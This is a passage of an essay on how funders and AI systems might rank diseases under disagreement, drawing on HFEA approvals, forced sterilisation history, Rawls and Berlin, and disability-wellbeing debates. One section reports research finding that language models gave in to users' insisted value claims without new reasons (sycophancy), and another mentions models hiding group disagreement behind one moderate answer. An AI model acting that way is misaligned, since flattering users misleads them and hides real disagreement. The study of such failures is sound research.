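In October 2024, four members of the HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee approved testing for two differences of sex development and a related disorder of the adrenal glands (*Statutory Approvals Committee*, 2024). In differences of sex development, a person's chromosomes, genitals or reproductive organs don't follow the usual male or female pattern. Many people with such differences call themselves intersex and don't think they have a disease. The effects of the conditions vary so much that some parents who pass on the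 gene variant have no symptoms. Members judged the conditions by the worst case, which included painful operations on the genitals, infertility and a life-threatening lack of adrenal hormones.

Judging by the worst case makes approval likely for any condition with a wide range of effects, though it is understandable because parents can't know how severely a child will be affected. The committee also counted the operations as part of the harm. Many intersex campaigners want doctors to stop performing such operations on young children, and if they are right, some of that harm comes from medicine.

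The committee received 16 public comments and noted that they gave a further perspective on the condition's impact, but its minutes don't record what the commenters wanted or any answer to them. When it approved another difference of sex development in May 2025, Genetic Alliance's statement arrived after members had received their papers, according to HFEA's *Statutory Approvals Committee* (2025). This is careful work by an accountable panel but falls well short of Kitcher's ideal. Patients contribute evidence, whereas in a priority-setting partnership they would take part in the debate.

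The procedure also starts with families who want to avoid a condition, so people who think the condition shouldn't be on the list have to notice the application and object. The HFEA's *PGT-M conditions* includes at least 19 numbered forms of recessive deafness. The law's preference against serious abnormalities applies to donors as well as embryos, according to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* (2008), so a British clinic probably couldn't have let Duchesneau and McCullough choose a donor for his deafness.

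An advantage of a public list is that the regulator can revise it. The HFEA is rechecking every condition on its list because treatments have improved, according to its *Authority meeting* (2026). The gene therapy Otarmeni treats DFNB9, one form of deafness on the list. If most children with DFNB9 could hear after treatment, the committee would have to ask whether the condition was still serious. Some deaf people would welcome its removal, but would say it should never have been listed.

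The HFEA couldn't do this for a whole ranking of diseases. Applications for embryo testing rose from 45 to 84 in a year, which put pressure on the committee's agendas. At 84 a year, the committee would need about 270 years to consider the 22,701 diseases in Every Cure's index. An AI system could do most of the sorting and send the committee only the disputed conditions, but someone would then have to check how the system decided which conditions were disputed.

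Cheap DNA sequencing already challenges this case-by-case approach, because clinics can now look for many conditions at once. In May 2026 the Authority agreed in principle that clinics testing for one approved condition could also look for some others. It rejected testing for everything on the list, since no clinic could explain more than 2,000 conditions to a couple and get their informed consent.

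### What AI developers say

AI developers also say that people should stay in charge, but they don't always mean the public. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Within limits set by OpenAI, its models should serve what people value and usually treat instructions as the clearest sign of that. If a funder tells a model to rank deafness as a disease, this principle gives the model a reason to do it. The model would then be deferring to the funder, who may never have consulted a deaf person.

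In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on questions where reasonable people's values differ, and generally not to volunteer its own opinions. That is good advice for a conversation about whether deafness is a disability, but it is harder to follow in a ranking, because giving deafness any score means taking a position, and so does leaving it out. A range of scores would avoid taking one position, but the funder would still have to choose.

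In November 2026, AI leaders publicly debated whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so and in many cases should. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, argued for keeping humans in charge. Newsweek reported that Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

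Ranking diseases could fall on either side of Amodei's distinction. A funder can treat it as a routine task. But if a government used the ranking to decide which kinds of people medicine should try to prevent, the AI would be helping to govern. Whether the AI is only completing a task depends on who chose the criteria and whether anyone can reject the result.

### Forced sterilisation

Democracies have sometimes made terrible decisions about whose births to prevent. In 1924 Virginia's legislature passed a law that let state institutions sterilise people they considered "feebleminded" or otherwise unfit to have children. The US Supreme Court upheld it by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), and Virginia then sterilised Carrie Buck, a young woman who had been committed to an institution after becoming pregnant. She said a relative of her foster parents had raped her. More than 30 states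 passed such laws, and doctors sterilised over 60,000 Americans under them.

Kitcher could reply that this was nothing like his ideal. Buck's lawyer had close ties to the institution and called no witnesses on her behalf. Virginia's poll tax kept most Black citizens and many poor white ones from voting. The supposed facts were also wrong. Officials had testified that Buck's baby daughter was below average, but she later made her school's honour roll. People who had met Buck and knew more about heredity would have been less likely to support the law.

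That is a good defence of the ideal, but a funder has to rely on real institutions. Sweden had a much broader electorate than Virginia, yet it passed its own sterilisation law in 1934. Over the next four decades, doctors there sterilised about 63,000 people, many under pressure. Better representation would probably have helped in both places, but a well-informed majority can still vote to harm a few people it considers a burden.

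Buck's case most challenges Heidari and Mohseni's view that decisions get authority from deliberation and voting. Virginia's legislators deliberated and voted, yet they had no right to sterilise Buck against her will. A sensible version of the view needs limits on what any public body can decide. For example, the public might be allowed to choose how much to spend on research into deafness, but not to force parents to test an embryo or a deaf adult to accept treatment. These limits would have protected Buck, but they wouldn't stop a government from funding only research that prevents disabled people's births, because nobody would be forced to use the results.

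### Agendas that follow the government

Elections can also redirect research before it is finished. In *Why Has US Health Research Shifted From Social and Environmental Factors*, published in the AMA Journal of Ethics, the bioethicist James Tabery says that the NIH grows under some administrations and shrinks under others. He adds that both American parties prefer cures to prevention because a baby saved by a new gene therapy makes a better story than clean air. That preference favours curing deafness over paying for interpreters, even if nobody in government objects to sign language.

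Organised patient groups and their donors may secure more funding and care for their disease than a fair deliberation would give it. More Americans have sickle cell disease than cystic fibrosis, but cystic fibrosis gets more research money and has more specialist clinics. Sickle cell disease mostly affects Black Americans, and participants in a deliberation would probably struggle to justify the difference to both groups of patients.

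AI could make a government's research priorities outlast its time in office. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, points out that the Genesis Mission, the White House's AI science programme, left out climate science under an administration that had downgraded climate research. A later government can change the priorities, but it will inherit laboratories, data and partnerships built around the old ones, so research outside the original plan may be slower and harder to fund. The administration's supporters could reply that voters chose it partly for its priorities. That is a fair defence of a budget that the next government can reverse, but a weaker defence of infrastructure that limits what later voters can choose.

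Governments also control less of the research agenda than one would expect from arguments about democracy. Tabery estimates that private industry pays for 70% to 80% of American health research. *Commercialization and the limits of well-ordered science* argues that Kitcher's ideal doesn't account enough for commercial changes in how science is organised. A public assembly could advise the NIH or a willing foundation, but a drug company could ignore it. To influence the company, a government would need to offer it money or change the rules on what it can sell.

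### People who can't vote

Most people whom medical research affects live outside the country that pays for it. Reiss and Kitcher report that malaria, pneumonia, diarrhoea and tuberculosis caused 21% of the global disease burden but received 0.31% of health research funding. They also give the burden and funding of several diseases for 2001, when the world spent $105.9 billion on health research and lost 1,470 million DALYs. Dividing the money in proportion to burden gives each disease about $72 per DALY:

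| Disease | Burden, million DALYs | Actual funding, $ million | Proportional share, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 46.5 | 288 | 3,350 |
| Tuberculosis | 34.7 | 378 | 2,500 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 148.2 | 9,402 | 10,680 |
| Diabetes | 16.2 | 1,653 | 1,170 |

Malaria received less than a tenth of its proportional share, while diabetes received more than its share. These figures are old, and the fair-share principle applies only if the diseases are about equally tractable. But tractability is unlikely to explain most of a twelvefold gap. Drug companies had little reason to work on malaria because most people who caught it were poor, and governments in rich countries faced little pressure from voters over deaths abroad.

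Kitcher's ideal includes people in every country, so it gives grounds for objecting to this gap that a national vote doesn't. The ideal also applies to contested conditions. American voters might choose to fund a gene therapy for deafness and expect those who don't want it to keep using interpreters. In a country with few interpreters or schools for deaf children, the same therapy could be much more valuable to a deaf child, or families might feel they had no real choice but to accept it. A funder could invite deaf people from such countries to help decide, and pay for their travel and interpreters, but these participants still couldn't vote out a government that ignored their advice.

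## Pluralism, or funding more than one idea of a good life

Some voters lose even when everyone deliberates well. If 60% of an assembly wants to spend a deafness budget on gene therapy and 40% wants to spend it on schools that teach in sign language, the assembly could give everything to gene therapy or fund some of each. Pluralists would usually fund both, because they think the minority may not be mistaken about what makes a life good.

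### Berlin and Rawls on disagreement

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that people have many goals, some of which conflict and cannot be measured against each other. If all values fit on one scale, he wrote, people could in principle make moral decisions with a slide rule. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he added that two people can want incompatible things without either being wrong, and that one person can be torn between values such as justice and mercy. Whatever they choose, they may lose something that nothing else replaces. A girl who gains her hearing can enjoy music and talk easily with strangers, but she may never belong to the deaf community as her deaf parents do. A large enough gain cancels that loss in a sum of DALYs, but Berlin would say the loss remains even if the choice was right.

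According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, Berlin distinguished moral disagreement from a difference in taste, such as liking coffee black or white. He believed that human beings share a core of values, and that the first duty of public policy is to "avoid extremes of suffering". Parfit (1991), in *Isaiah Berlin*, pointed out that people can still compare things that have no common scale. A funder that agrees with Berlin can therefore rank many diseases, even if it leaves deafness unranked.

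John Rawls started from the fact that conscientious citizens in a free society disagree about religion, morality and how to live, partly because their upbringing and work have given them different experiences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains. Even people free of prejudice and self-interest would disagree, according to the encyclopedia's *Public Reason*, so better information won't necessarily end the disagreement. Because citizens still have to live under the same laws, Rawls concluded that the state may use its power only within a basic framework that all of them could reasonably be expected to accept. Catholics can't reasonably expect atheists to accept Catholic doctrine as the basis of the law, and a hearing majority can't reasonably expect deaf people to accept institutions founded on the belief that deaf lives go worse.

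The two arguments support each other. If Berlin is right, even a perfectly informed funder may find no single correct ranking of diseases. If he is wrong and such a ranking exists, Rawls gives a reason not to impose it on people who reasonably reject it.

Rawls's argument applies less clearly to budgets than to laws. He meant his demand for shared reasons mainly for fundamental matters, such as who may vote, and thought it applied weakly, if at all, to decisions like how much to spend on national parks. Medical research can raise a fundamental matter even when it looks like ordinary spending, because a government that pays to prevent the births of people with a certain trait affects the equal standing of citizens who have it. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* raises another objection, that reasonable people agree on only a few, very abstract political questions. Everyone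 may accept that deaf people are equal citizens and still disagree about gene therapy. This is a serious obstacle to agreeing on a whole budget, but people may still agree on part of one.

### Pluralism in AI models

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways to make a language model pluralistic.

The first is to present the range of reasonable views, called Overton pluralism. If someone asked whether deafness is a disease, the model would give both the medical view and the view that deaf people are a linguistic minority. A view counts as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or many people agree with it. Developers could find such views by surveying people, grouping similar replies and dropping those with too little support. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used separate models for different communities and another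 to merge their answers, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to do all of this. The danger is false balance, in which a fringe opinion looks as respectable as a well-supported one, though showing how much support each view has would help. A funder would still have to turn the list of views into a budget.

In steerable pluralism, the user sets the values. A foundation that regards deafness as a human difference could ask the model for a ranking on that basis. This is more flexible than changing the weights in Every Cure's index, because the foundation can treat deafness differently from depression. However, the foundation's view then decides the result. If it instead asks for "the deaf view", the model may produce a stereotype and hide the disagreements among deaf people.

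Distributional pluralism means that a model's answers match the spread of opinion in a population. If 50% of people favour prevention, 30% treatment and 20% social support, the model gives those answers in the same proportions. Sorensen and colleagues found some evidence that the usual training methods make models worse at this.

A model can also match overall opinion while being badly wrong about each group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one favouring an option by 80% to 20% and the other opposing it by the same margin. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right. Suppose the option is a cure for deafness, which most people in a hearing group want and most in a deaf group don't. The model would pass a test of overall opinion while reporting that most of the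 deaf group want the cure and most of the hearing group don't.

Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that aimed at a specific kind of pluralism and compared a model with a specific human population. None tested whether a model could cover the range of views within a country or subgroup, so developers have little evidence that a model asked about autism can describe the disagreements among autistic people.

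### Keeping disagreement visible

A model can express a range of views across its conversations and still agree with whoever is using it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that this is the main way current models fail at pluralism. Suppose a drug company executive tells a model that deafness obviously needs a cure, and the head of a deaf organisation tells it the opposite. If the model agrees with both, its answers cover both views, but neither person has met any disagreement. Each may also cite the model's answer as independent support.

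Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to do three things in conversation. Scoping means saying that a view is one of several. Signalling means pointing out when the user's view conflicts with the evidence or with other reasonable views. Repair means changing position only for a good reason, such as new evidence or a value nobody had considered, and not because the user insists.

To test this, they wrote 198 short conversations in which a user made a claim involving values and then insisted on it without giving a new reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's view in 73.2% of them, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4% of a subset of 100. Coders judged only 18.4% of Claude's changes and 11.2% of GPT-4o's to be principled. The models shifted least on claims that someone could check against facts, and most on questions about relationships and work. The question of whether deafness is a disease is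 more like the latter.

These figures probably overstate the problem. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so moving toward them wasn't always a mistake. Coders also counted ambiguous changes as giving in, and both models are well behind current ones. But even a much lower rate would matter to a funder who wants a second opinion on a list of diseases.

People can also disagree about what makes a change principled. Suppose a model lowers its score for deafness after a deaf woman describes her childhood. A coder who accepts only published research would say the model gave in to her, while another would consider her experience a good reason for the change. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest reporting results under several standards.

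Other researchers describe similar failures. For *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 prompts that involved conflicting goals, disagreement between groups or missing information. Only 13.7% of 364 responses from four models handled these properly. The prompts were designed to expose failures, so ordinary conversations would probably go better. They argue that models fail partly because developers often discard training examples on which people disagree, which teaches models to expect a consensus. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) warns of "alignment-induced consensus", in which one moderate answer conceals groups with incompatible values. A model that does this might put deafness in the middle of a ranking, where neither people who consider it a serious disease nor people who consider it a human difference would put it.

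### Three ways to divide $100 million

Research budgets have an advantage over single answers because a funder can divide them. Suppose a funder has $100 million a year for research on Down syndrome. Groups with 50%, 30% and 20% of the vote favour different programmes:

- Prevention, mainly better prenatal and embryo tests (50%)
- Treatment, such as drugs to improve memory and learning (30%)
- Social support, such as research on schools, jobs and housing (20%)

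There are also $60 million of good projects on heart disease and dementia in people with Down syndrome. These are no group's first choice, but all three like them. The table shows how many points each group gives to every $1 million spent on a programme, with 1 for its favourite and 0 for something it considers worthless.

| Spending on | Prevention group | Treatment group | Support group |
|---|---|---|---|
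| Prevention | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Treatment | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Social support | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Heart disease and dementia | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The support group gives prevention a negative score because it fears that better tests would make life harder for people with Down syndrome. Three rules for dividing the money give these totals:

| Rule | Prevention group | Treatment group | Support group |
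|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 100 | 0 | −40 |
| Proportional shares | 63 | 34 | 0 |
| Common ground first | 67 | 62 | 48 |

If the winner takes all, the whole budget goes to prevention. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, discuss a similar rule, under which a person who is unsure which moral theory is right follows the one that seems most likely. They object that the result depends on how people count theories. Someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism, but divides that confidence equally among ten versions of it, would have to follow egoism if she gave it the remaining 10%. Similarly, if the prevention group split evenly between supporters of prenatal tests and supporters of embryo selection, each would have 25%, and treatment would win with 30%.

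Proportional shares avoid this problem, because the two halves of the prevention group would still get $50 million between them. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, think many people find this rule natural when they are unsure where to donate. They report that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) divides its money among "worldviews" in roughly this way.

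But programmes can cancel each other out. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes having children. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the population stays the same. Buying mosquito nets to protect children from malaria would have been better under both theories, although neither ranks nets first. Similarly, under proportional shares, the support group gains 20 points from its own $20 million and loses 20 from the $50 million for prevention, leaving it with no net gain.

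Under the third rule, the funder first pays for the $60 million of heart and dementia projects, then divides the remaining $40 million in proportion, giving $20 million to prevention, $12 million to treatment and $8 million to support. Every group does better than under proportional shares. Each group only has to prefer the deal to what it would get without one, so nobody has to compare one group's points with another's. This fits Berlin's view that there may be no common scale.

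The prevention group would still rather take the whole budget, so the rule for what happens if talks fail matters. Newberry and Ord propose a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to a person's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If the three groups used this rule and failed to agree, the whole budget would have a 50% chance of going to prevention, a 30% chance of going to treatment, and a 20% chance of going to support. The prevention group would score 63 on average, so it has a reason to accept a deal that scores 67. If the largest group always won, the prevention group would have no such reason.

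### Heart disease and dementia in Down syndrome

The common ground in this example includes repairing heart defects. About half of babies with Down syndrome have one, and surgeons can now repair most of them. This is one reason life expectancy for people with the syndrome in the United States has risen from about 25 years in the early 1980s to about 60.

Many people with Down syndrome now live long enough to develop Alzheimer's disease. They have three copies of a gene on chromosome 21 for a protein from which the brain makes amyloid, the substance that forms plaques in Alzheimer's. They therefore produce more amyloid, and nearly all have plaques by 40. More than 90% eventually develop dementia, typically in their fifties. Yet researchers have usually excluded them from trials of Alzheimer's drugs.

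A woman with Down syndrome whose dementia stops her recognising her sister has lost something she valued, and a funder can see this without deciding whether her extra chromosome is a disease. Someone who favours prevention can support research on her dementia because dementia is terrible for anyone. Someone who favours treatment may support it in the hope that it leads to drugs for everyone with Alzheimer's, and someone who favours better services may support it because they want her to keep her job and flat for longer.

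Rawls called this kind of agreement, which each person supports for their own moral reasons, an overlapping consensus. In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) described a truce between interest groups as dependent on lucky circumstances, and he thought an overlapping consensus would last longer. If the prevention group grew to 70% of voters, it might demand more of the $40 million, but it would still have its own reasons to fund dementia research.

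It might object that preventing Down syndrome would also prevent the dementia, perhaps more cheaply. But everyone with Down syndrome who will turn 50 before 2076 has already been born, so no prenatal test can help them.

The agreement has limits. A drug that lowered amyloid would leave a woman with Down syndrome otherwise much as she is. Silencing the whole extra chromosome might protect her from dementia too, but it could change how she thinks and learns. Some families would welcome that and others would hate it, so a funder couldn't count silencing the chromosome as common ground.

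The NIH already pays for research of this kind. Its INCLUDE project, which began in 2018, studies conditions that often accompany Down syndrome, including heart defects and Alzheimer's. The OpenAI Foundation could do the same within its Alzheimer's programme by ensuring that its grantees collect data from people with Down syndrome. An AI system could look for more common ground by scoring projects under each of several conceptions of a good life and listing first those that do well under all of them. For autism, it would probably rank research on anxiety and epilepsy highly. Deafness would be harder because surgeons and signers agree that a deaf baby needs to learn a language early but may disagree about which one.

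### A cheap test is not neutral

Options can affect each other, which complicates the claim pluralists sometimes make that they are only keeping options open and letting people choose. Suppose the prevention money produces a $50 test within three years, while the research on support takes fifteen years to improve schools. Doctors and relatives might come to expect parents to take the test long before the schools improved. How much pressure parents would feel is an empirical question, but a funder can't assume there will be none.

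The political philosopher Alan Patten distinguishes three kinds of neutrality. A policy can be neutral in its effects, in its intentions, or in its treatment of rival views, meaning that it accommodates them equally. A research budget is unlikely to be neutral in its effects. Even refusing to develop the test would leave some parents who wanted it with a child they felt unable to care for. Patten defends neutrality of treatment, and a divided budget comes closer to that than one that funds a single view.

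Equal treatment still takes more than dividing money fairly. The funder could start the work on support several years before the work on the test. It could also require the test's developers to pay for accurate information about life with Down syndrome, including from adults who have it. These steps would delay the test for some couples who want it now. A short delay seems reasonable, but a long one would amount to siding with the support group.

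### Views that deserve no share

A funder that divides its budget in proportion to public opinion will also fund cruel ideas that are popular. In Virginia in 1924, it would have spent part of its budget on forced sterilisation. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, proposes a system that would first exclude positions that fall below a universal moral threshold and then weigh the rest, including those of local cultures. Berlin's belief in a shared core of values allows for a similar limit.

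Agreeing on the threshold is the hard part, because each side may want to exclude the other. Some opponents of embryo selection consider it killing, and some disabled activists consider prevention a form of eugenics. Rawls's idea of a reasonable citizen gives a usable standard. Reasonable citizens may be sure they are right, but they won't force their view of a good life on others who are equally willing to cooperate. This standard rules out forced sterilisation and compulsory embryo tests, but allows people to pay for voluntary tests or campaign against them.

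Dividing the budget won't satisfy someone who believes that discarding an embryo kills a person, because she wants none of the money spent on it. Kaczmarek and colleagues make a related point about pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers. Someone torn between two moral theories about this can't push him halfway, and dangling only his legs over the track would still violate his rights. Similarly, a regulator deciding whether to allow an embryo test can't give 50% permission. Divided budgets therefore help more with disputes about deafness, where most people can live with some spending they dislike, than with disputes about whether embryos have a right to life.

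### Who sets the shares

Somebody has to set the shares, such as 50% for prevention and 20% for support. The moral parliament was designed for one person, whose confidence in each theory sets its number of delegates. A funder could use its own confidence in each view, but then the funder's opinion decides. If it uses votes instead, it has to choose whose votes count. Support might get 20% of the public's votes but 70% of the votes of people with Down syndrome and their families. Pluralism doesn't settle which figure to use, so the funder also needs some deference, either to the people with the condition or to a public assembly.

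But mistakes about the shares do less damage when the funder divides the money. Suppose prevention leads treatment by 41% to 39% in one survey, and the order reverses in the next. If the winner takes everything, all $100 million moves. With proportional shares, $2 million moves. If the funder pays for the common ground first, only $800,000 moves, and the $60 million for heart disease and dementia doesn't depend on the survey.

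Groups can also lie about what they want. The support group could pretend to dislike heart disease research to win more money for schools in return for accepting it. The funder could reduce this by asking group members what they want individually and in private, before they know what the other groups want. It could also publish the scores, because a charity for people with Down syndrome would be embarrassed to claim that their heart defects don't matter.

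### Programmes too small to work

Splitting resources between two options can be worse than spending them all on either one. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flooded mine with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. A rescuer with enough bricks to block one shaft could save all the animals in it. If she divides the bricks between the shafts, every animal drowns. Doing nothing would be better, because 6 giraffes and 12 canaries would then survive.

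Medical research can have similar thresholds. Suppose a useful drug trial costs $30 million. The treatment group's $12 million a year won't pay for one, and researchers may learn nothing from 40% of a trial. The group could save its share for three years to reach $36 million. The groups could also take turns spending the $40 million. Over ten years, prevention would get five turns, treatment three and support two. But a laboratory can't easily close between turns, and a group whose turn comes last has to trust the others to keep the agreement. Saving is therefore better for a single trial, while taking turns is better for buildings or large sets of data.

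Some programmes need less money. A study of how to help people with Down syndrome keep their jobs might cost $2 million, so the support group could pay for four such studies a year from its $8 million.

Funders can also specialise in different programmes. A foundation with only $1 million should probably choose one, as long as it checks what other funders support. If every small foundation chose the most popular programme, the others would get nothing, and research as a whole would be no more pluralistic than a winner-takes-all vote. In British autism research, for example, a small foundation could have changed much more by funding neglected work on services than by adding to the money for biology.

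## Does disability make a life go worse?

A funder that divides its deafness budget between people who want a cure and people who don't must still decide how large that budget should be. The answer depends partly on whether deafness makes a person's life go worse. Aggregation requires a disability weight for deafness, while deference requires no weight but assumes that people with a condition are good judges of their own lives. If most deaf people think their lives go well and they are right, a high weight exaggerates the harm. If they think so only because they have stopped hoping for more, a funder that takes their word for it could deny them help they would welcome.

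### Mere difference and bad difference

In *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability* (2014), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends the view, common among disability activists, that a disability makes a person different but doesn't by itself make her worse off. She calls this the mere-difference view. A gay man in a hostile country may have a worse life than his straight brother, but most people would blame the hostility, and Barnes thinks about disability in roughly the same way. On the opposing bad-difference view, disabled people would tend to be worse off even if everyone treated them fairly.

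Barnes's view is milder than critics often suggest. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* (2016), she writes that her own limited mobility would put her at a disadvantage in running and lifting in any society. She denies only that such losses are systematically connected to how well a person's life goes overall.

According to the bioethics news site BioEdge, Kahane and Savulescu hold what they call the "detrimental difference view". They argue that disability tends to take away good options even where nobody is prejudiced. A deaf woman can't listen to classical music, but a hearing woman can learn to sign and could even give up her hearing.

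Barnes replies that deaf people have experiences that hearing people lack, and that having more options doesn't reliably make people better off. Ebenezer Scrooge has far more options than his clerk Bob Cratchit, but nobody assumes that Scrooge has the better life. The example shows that someone with fewer options can live better, but not that losing options is harmless on average. Few people would say that poverty like Cratchit's is harmless on average. *What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* argues that Barnes's opponents should claim only that a person is likely to be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without one. Disability weights are averages, so this is the claim that matters for a ranking based on them.

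Barnes could accept much of that claim about today's world, because disabled people are more often poor, unemployed and isolated. She and her opponents might agree on a weight for deafness today and disagree only about how much of that weight would remain in a fair society.

Barnes's best argument is that people have a long record of ignoring what marginalised groups say about their own lives, as they did with gay people in the 1950s, and have done great harm as a result. She concludes that outsiders need very good reasons, not just a feeling that deafness must be awful, before they decide that disabled activists are wrong. That seems right, though activists don't speak for every disabled person, and people who say a disability has made their lives worse deserve the same hearing.

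### Would it be acceptable to make someone deaf?

Critics object that if deafness were only a difference, like hair colour, there would be nothing wrong with making someone deaf. Almost everyone, including Barnes, thinks that doing so would be wrong.

Part of her answer is that becoming disabled can be a serious harm even if being disabled isn't. A violinist who goes deaf at forty loses her career, has to find new ways to communicate and may lose friends who won't learn them. The harms of this transition make it wrong to deafen her, even if she would have been just as happy had she been born deaf. Similarly, it would be wrong to move a Portuguese woman to Japan against her will, although people live good lives in Japan.

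Because a newborn has no career or language to lose, Barnes relies more on a principle of non-interference for babies, which counts against changing traits that shape who a child will become, such as sexual orientation. Awkwardly, the principle also seems to count against curing a deaf baby. Barnes answers that causing deafness can still be worse than removing it, since a deaf child will face discrimination that a hearing child won't. She adds that people can hold the mere-difference view without sharing her opinion about cures.

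Kahane and Savulescu think these answers miss the obvious explanation, that deafness is bad for the child. Barnes sees no reason to expect one explanation for every case, because people can cause disability in so many ways. Andrić and Wündisch (2015), in *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?*, side with her critics. *Why Inflicting Disability is Wrong* argues that transition costs and non-interference both fail in several cases.

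Suppose an infection is about to make a newborn deaf, with no other effects, and a cheap drug would stop it. The baby would have almost nothing to adjust to, and the principle of non-interference gives her parents no reason to act. Most people would still think they should give her the drug. Barnes can point to the discrimination the child would otherwise face, but she would struggle to explain why the parents should give the drug in a fair society. This counts against her view but doesn't refute it, because most people who judge the case have never been deaf, and she has given reasons to distrust outsiders' intuitions.

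The dispute leaves room for medical research. Barnes sees nothing wrong with spending money on preventing or removing disabilities, because some disabled people want this and might still want it in a fairer world. But she objects to treating cures as an obvious good, or as the main answer to disabled people's problems.

### Pain, early death and lost function

The word "disability" covers conditions too different for one answer. In *Is disability mere difference?*, Bognar describes a condition that can cause constant, unbearable pain, and imagines another whose only effect is early death. Dying young surely harms someone who wants to go on living, so the mere-difference view can't be true of every disability. But in *Wellbeing, Opportunity, and Selecting for Disability*, Schroeder notes that many people have argued that deafness and achondroplasia (a form of dwarfism) don't reduce well-being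 at all.

Schroeder sets aside conditions that involve a lot of pain or greatly shorten life. He thinks both sides accept four claims about the rest:

- People without a disability greatly underestimate how well disabled people's lives go.
- Injustice accounts for a significant part of any gap in well-being.
- A lifelong disability does less harm per year than one acquired later, because the person has less to relearn.
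- The same disability can make one person's life better and another's worse.

From these claims he argues for his Not-Very-Bad Thesis, that in a tolerant and just society, lifelong disabilities like deafness would on average do at most small to moderate harm to well-being. Savulescu and Kahane seem to agree about achondroplasia, which they have called "at most a mild disability" apart from the effects of prejudice. So for conditions like these, the philosophers disagree about whether there is no harm or a fairly small one. Their views could support a weight of 0 or 0.1, but hardly one like the 0.658 for a severe episode of depression.

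Depression also differs from deafness in that unhappiness is one of its symptoms. A depressed man who rates his life as miserable is describing his illness, while a deaf man's rating measures something separate from his hearing. Someone could therefore justify scoring the two conditions differently in an index like Every Cure's without deciding whether deafness is a disease.

Many conditions combine undisputed harms with disputed ones. Achondroplasia makes people short, but it can also narrow the spinal canal and cause severe pain. A funder can count the pain as a harm without deciding whether being short is one.

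### The disability paradox

In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) asked why many people with serious, lasting disabilities rate their lives highly when most outsiders assume those lives are undesirable. They interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Both contented and discontented people thought quality of life depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit and on good relationships. According to *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease*, those who gave low ratings often reported pain and fatigue. This fits the distinction between pain and lost function.

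Serious disability doesn't always ruin a life, since 54.3% of the seriously disabled people in the group rated their lives as good. But nearly half didn't, and without a comparable figure for people who aren't disabled, this result can't show that disabled people are as satisfied as everyone else.

A 1994 study of people with high-level quadriplegia, whose spinal injuries had paralysed their arms and legs, found a sharper contrast. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, reports that 86% of them rated their quality of life as average or better, while only 17% of emergency staff expected to do the same after such an injury. Gill helped Not Dead Yet, a campaign group that opposes assisted suicide, to compile the figures, so they may be a favourable selection, and the patients were all survivors. Still, the 69-point gap is large, and emergency staff see more of these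 injuries than almost anyone.

Other surveys of people with spinal cord injuries found much less positive results. *Quality of life and subjective well-being comparison*, a Chinese study, separated patients injured in accidents from those whose spinal cord damage had another cause, such as disease. About 64% of the accident group and 72% of the other group were at least slightly dissatisfied with life, and both groups scored below healthy people. Differences in income, wheelchair access, family support or the survey questions might explain the contrast with the American figures. Whatever the reason, a single weight for spinal cord injury would be wrong for many people.

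### What people with Down syndrome report

Brian Skotko and colleagues ran the best-known survey of people with Down syndrome. They wrote to 4,924 households on the mailing lists of six American Down syndrome organisations, according to Medical Xpress' *Parents, siblings, and people with Down syndrome report positive experiences* (2011). The 284 people with the syndrome who replied had an average age of 23. 99% said they were happy with their lives, 97% liked who they were and 86% said they could make friends easily. In a companion survey of 2,044 parents, 4% said they regretted having their child.

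These figures are good evidence that many people with Down syndrome enjoy their lives, but the 99% isn't a reliable estimate for everyone who has it. Only about 17% of those asked replied. If 70% of the others were happy, the share for everyone asked would be about 75%. Families who join such organisations may also be coping better than most, and the respondents were mostly white and well off. Saha adds that the researchers didn't observe anyone directly, and that people who couldn't speak or had very low abilities couldn't complete the survey.

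Given the average age, few respondents would have reached the point at which dementia usually begins, and most (84%) lived with a parent or guardian. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the life of a woman of 55 whose parents have died and whose memory is failing.

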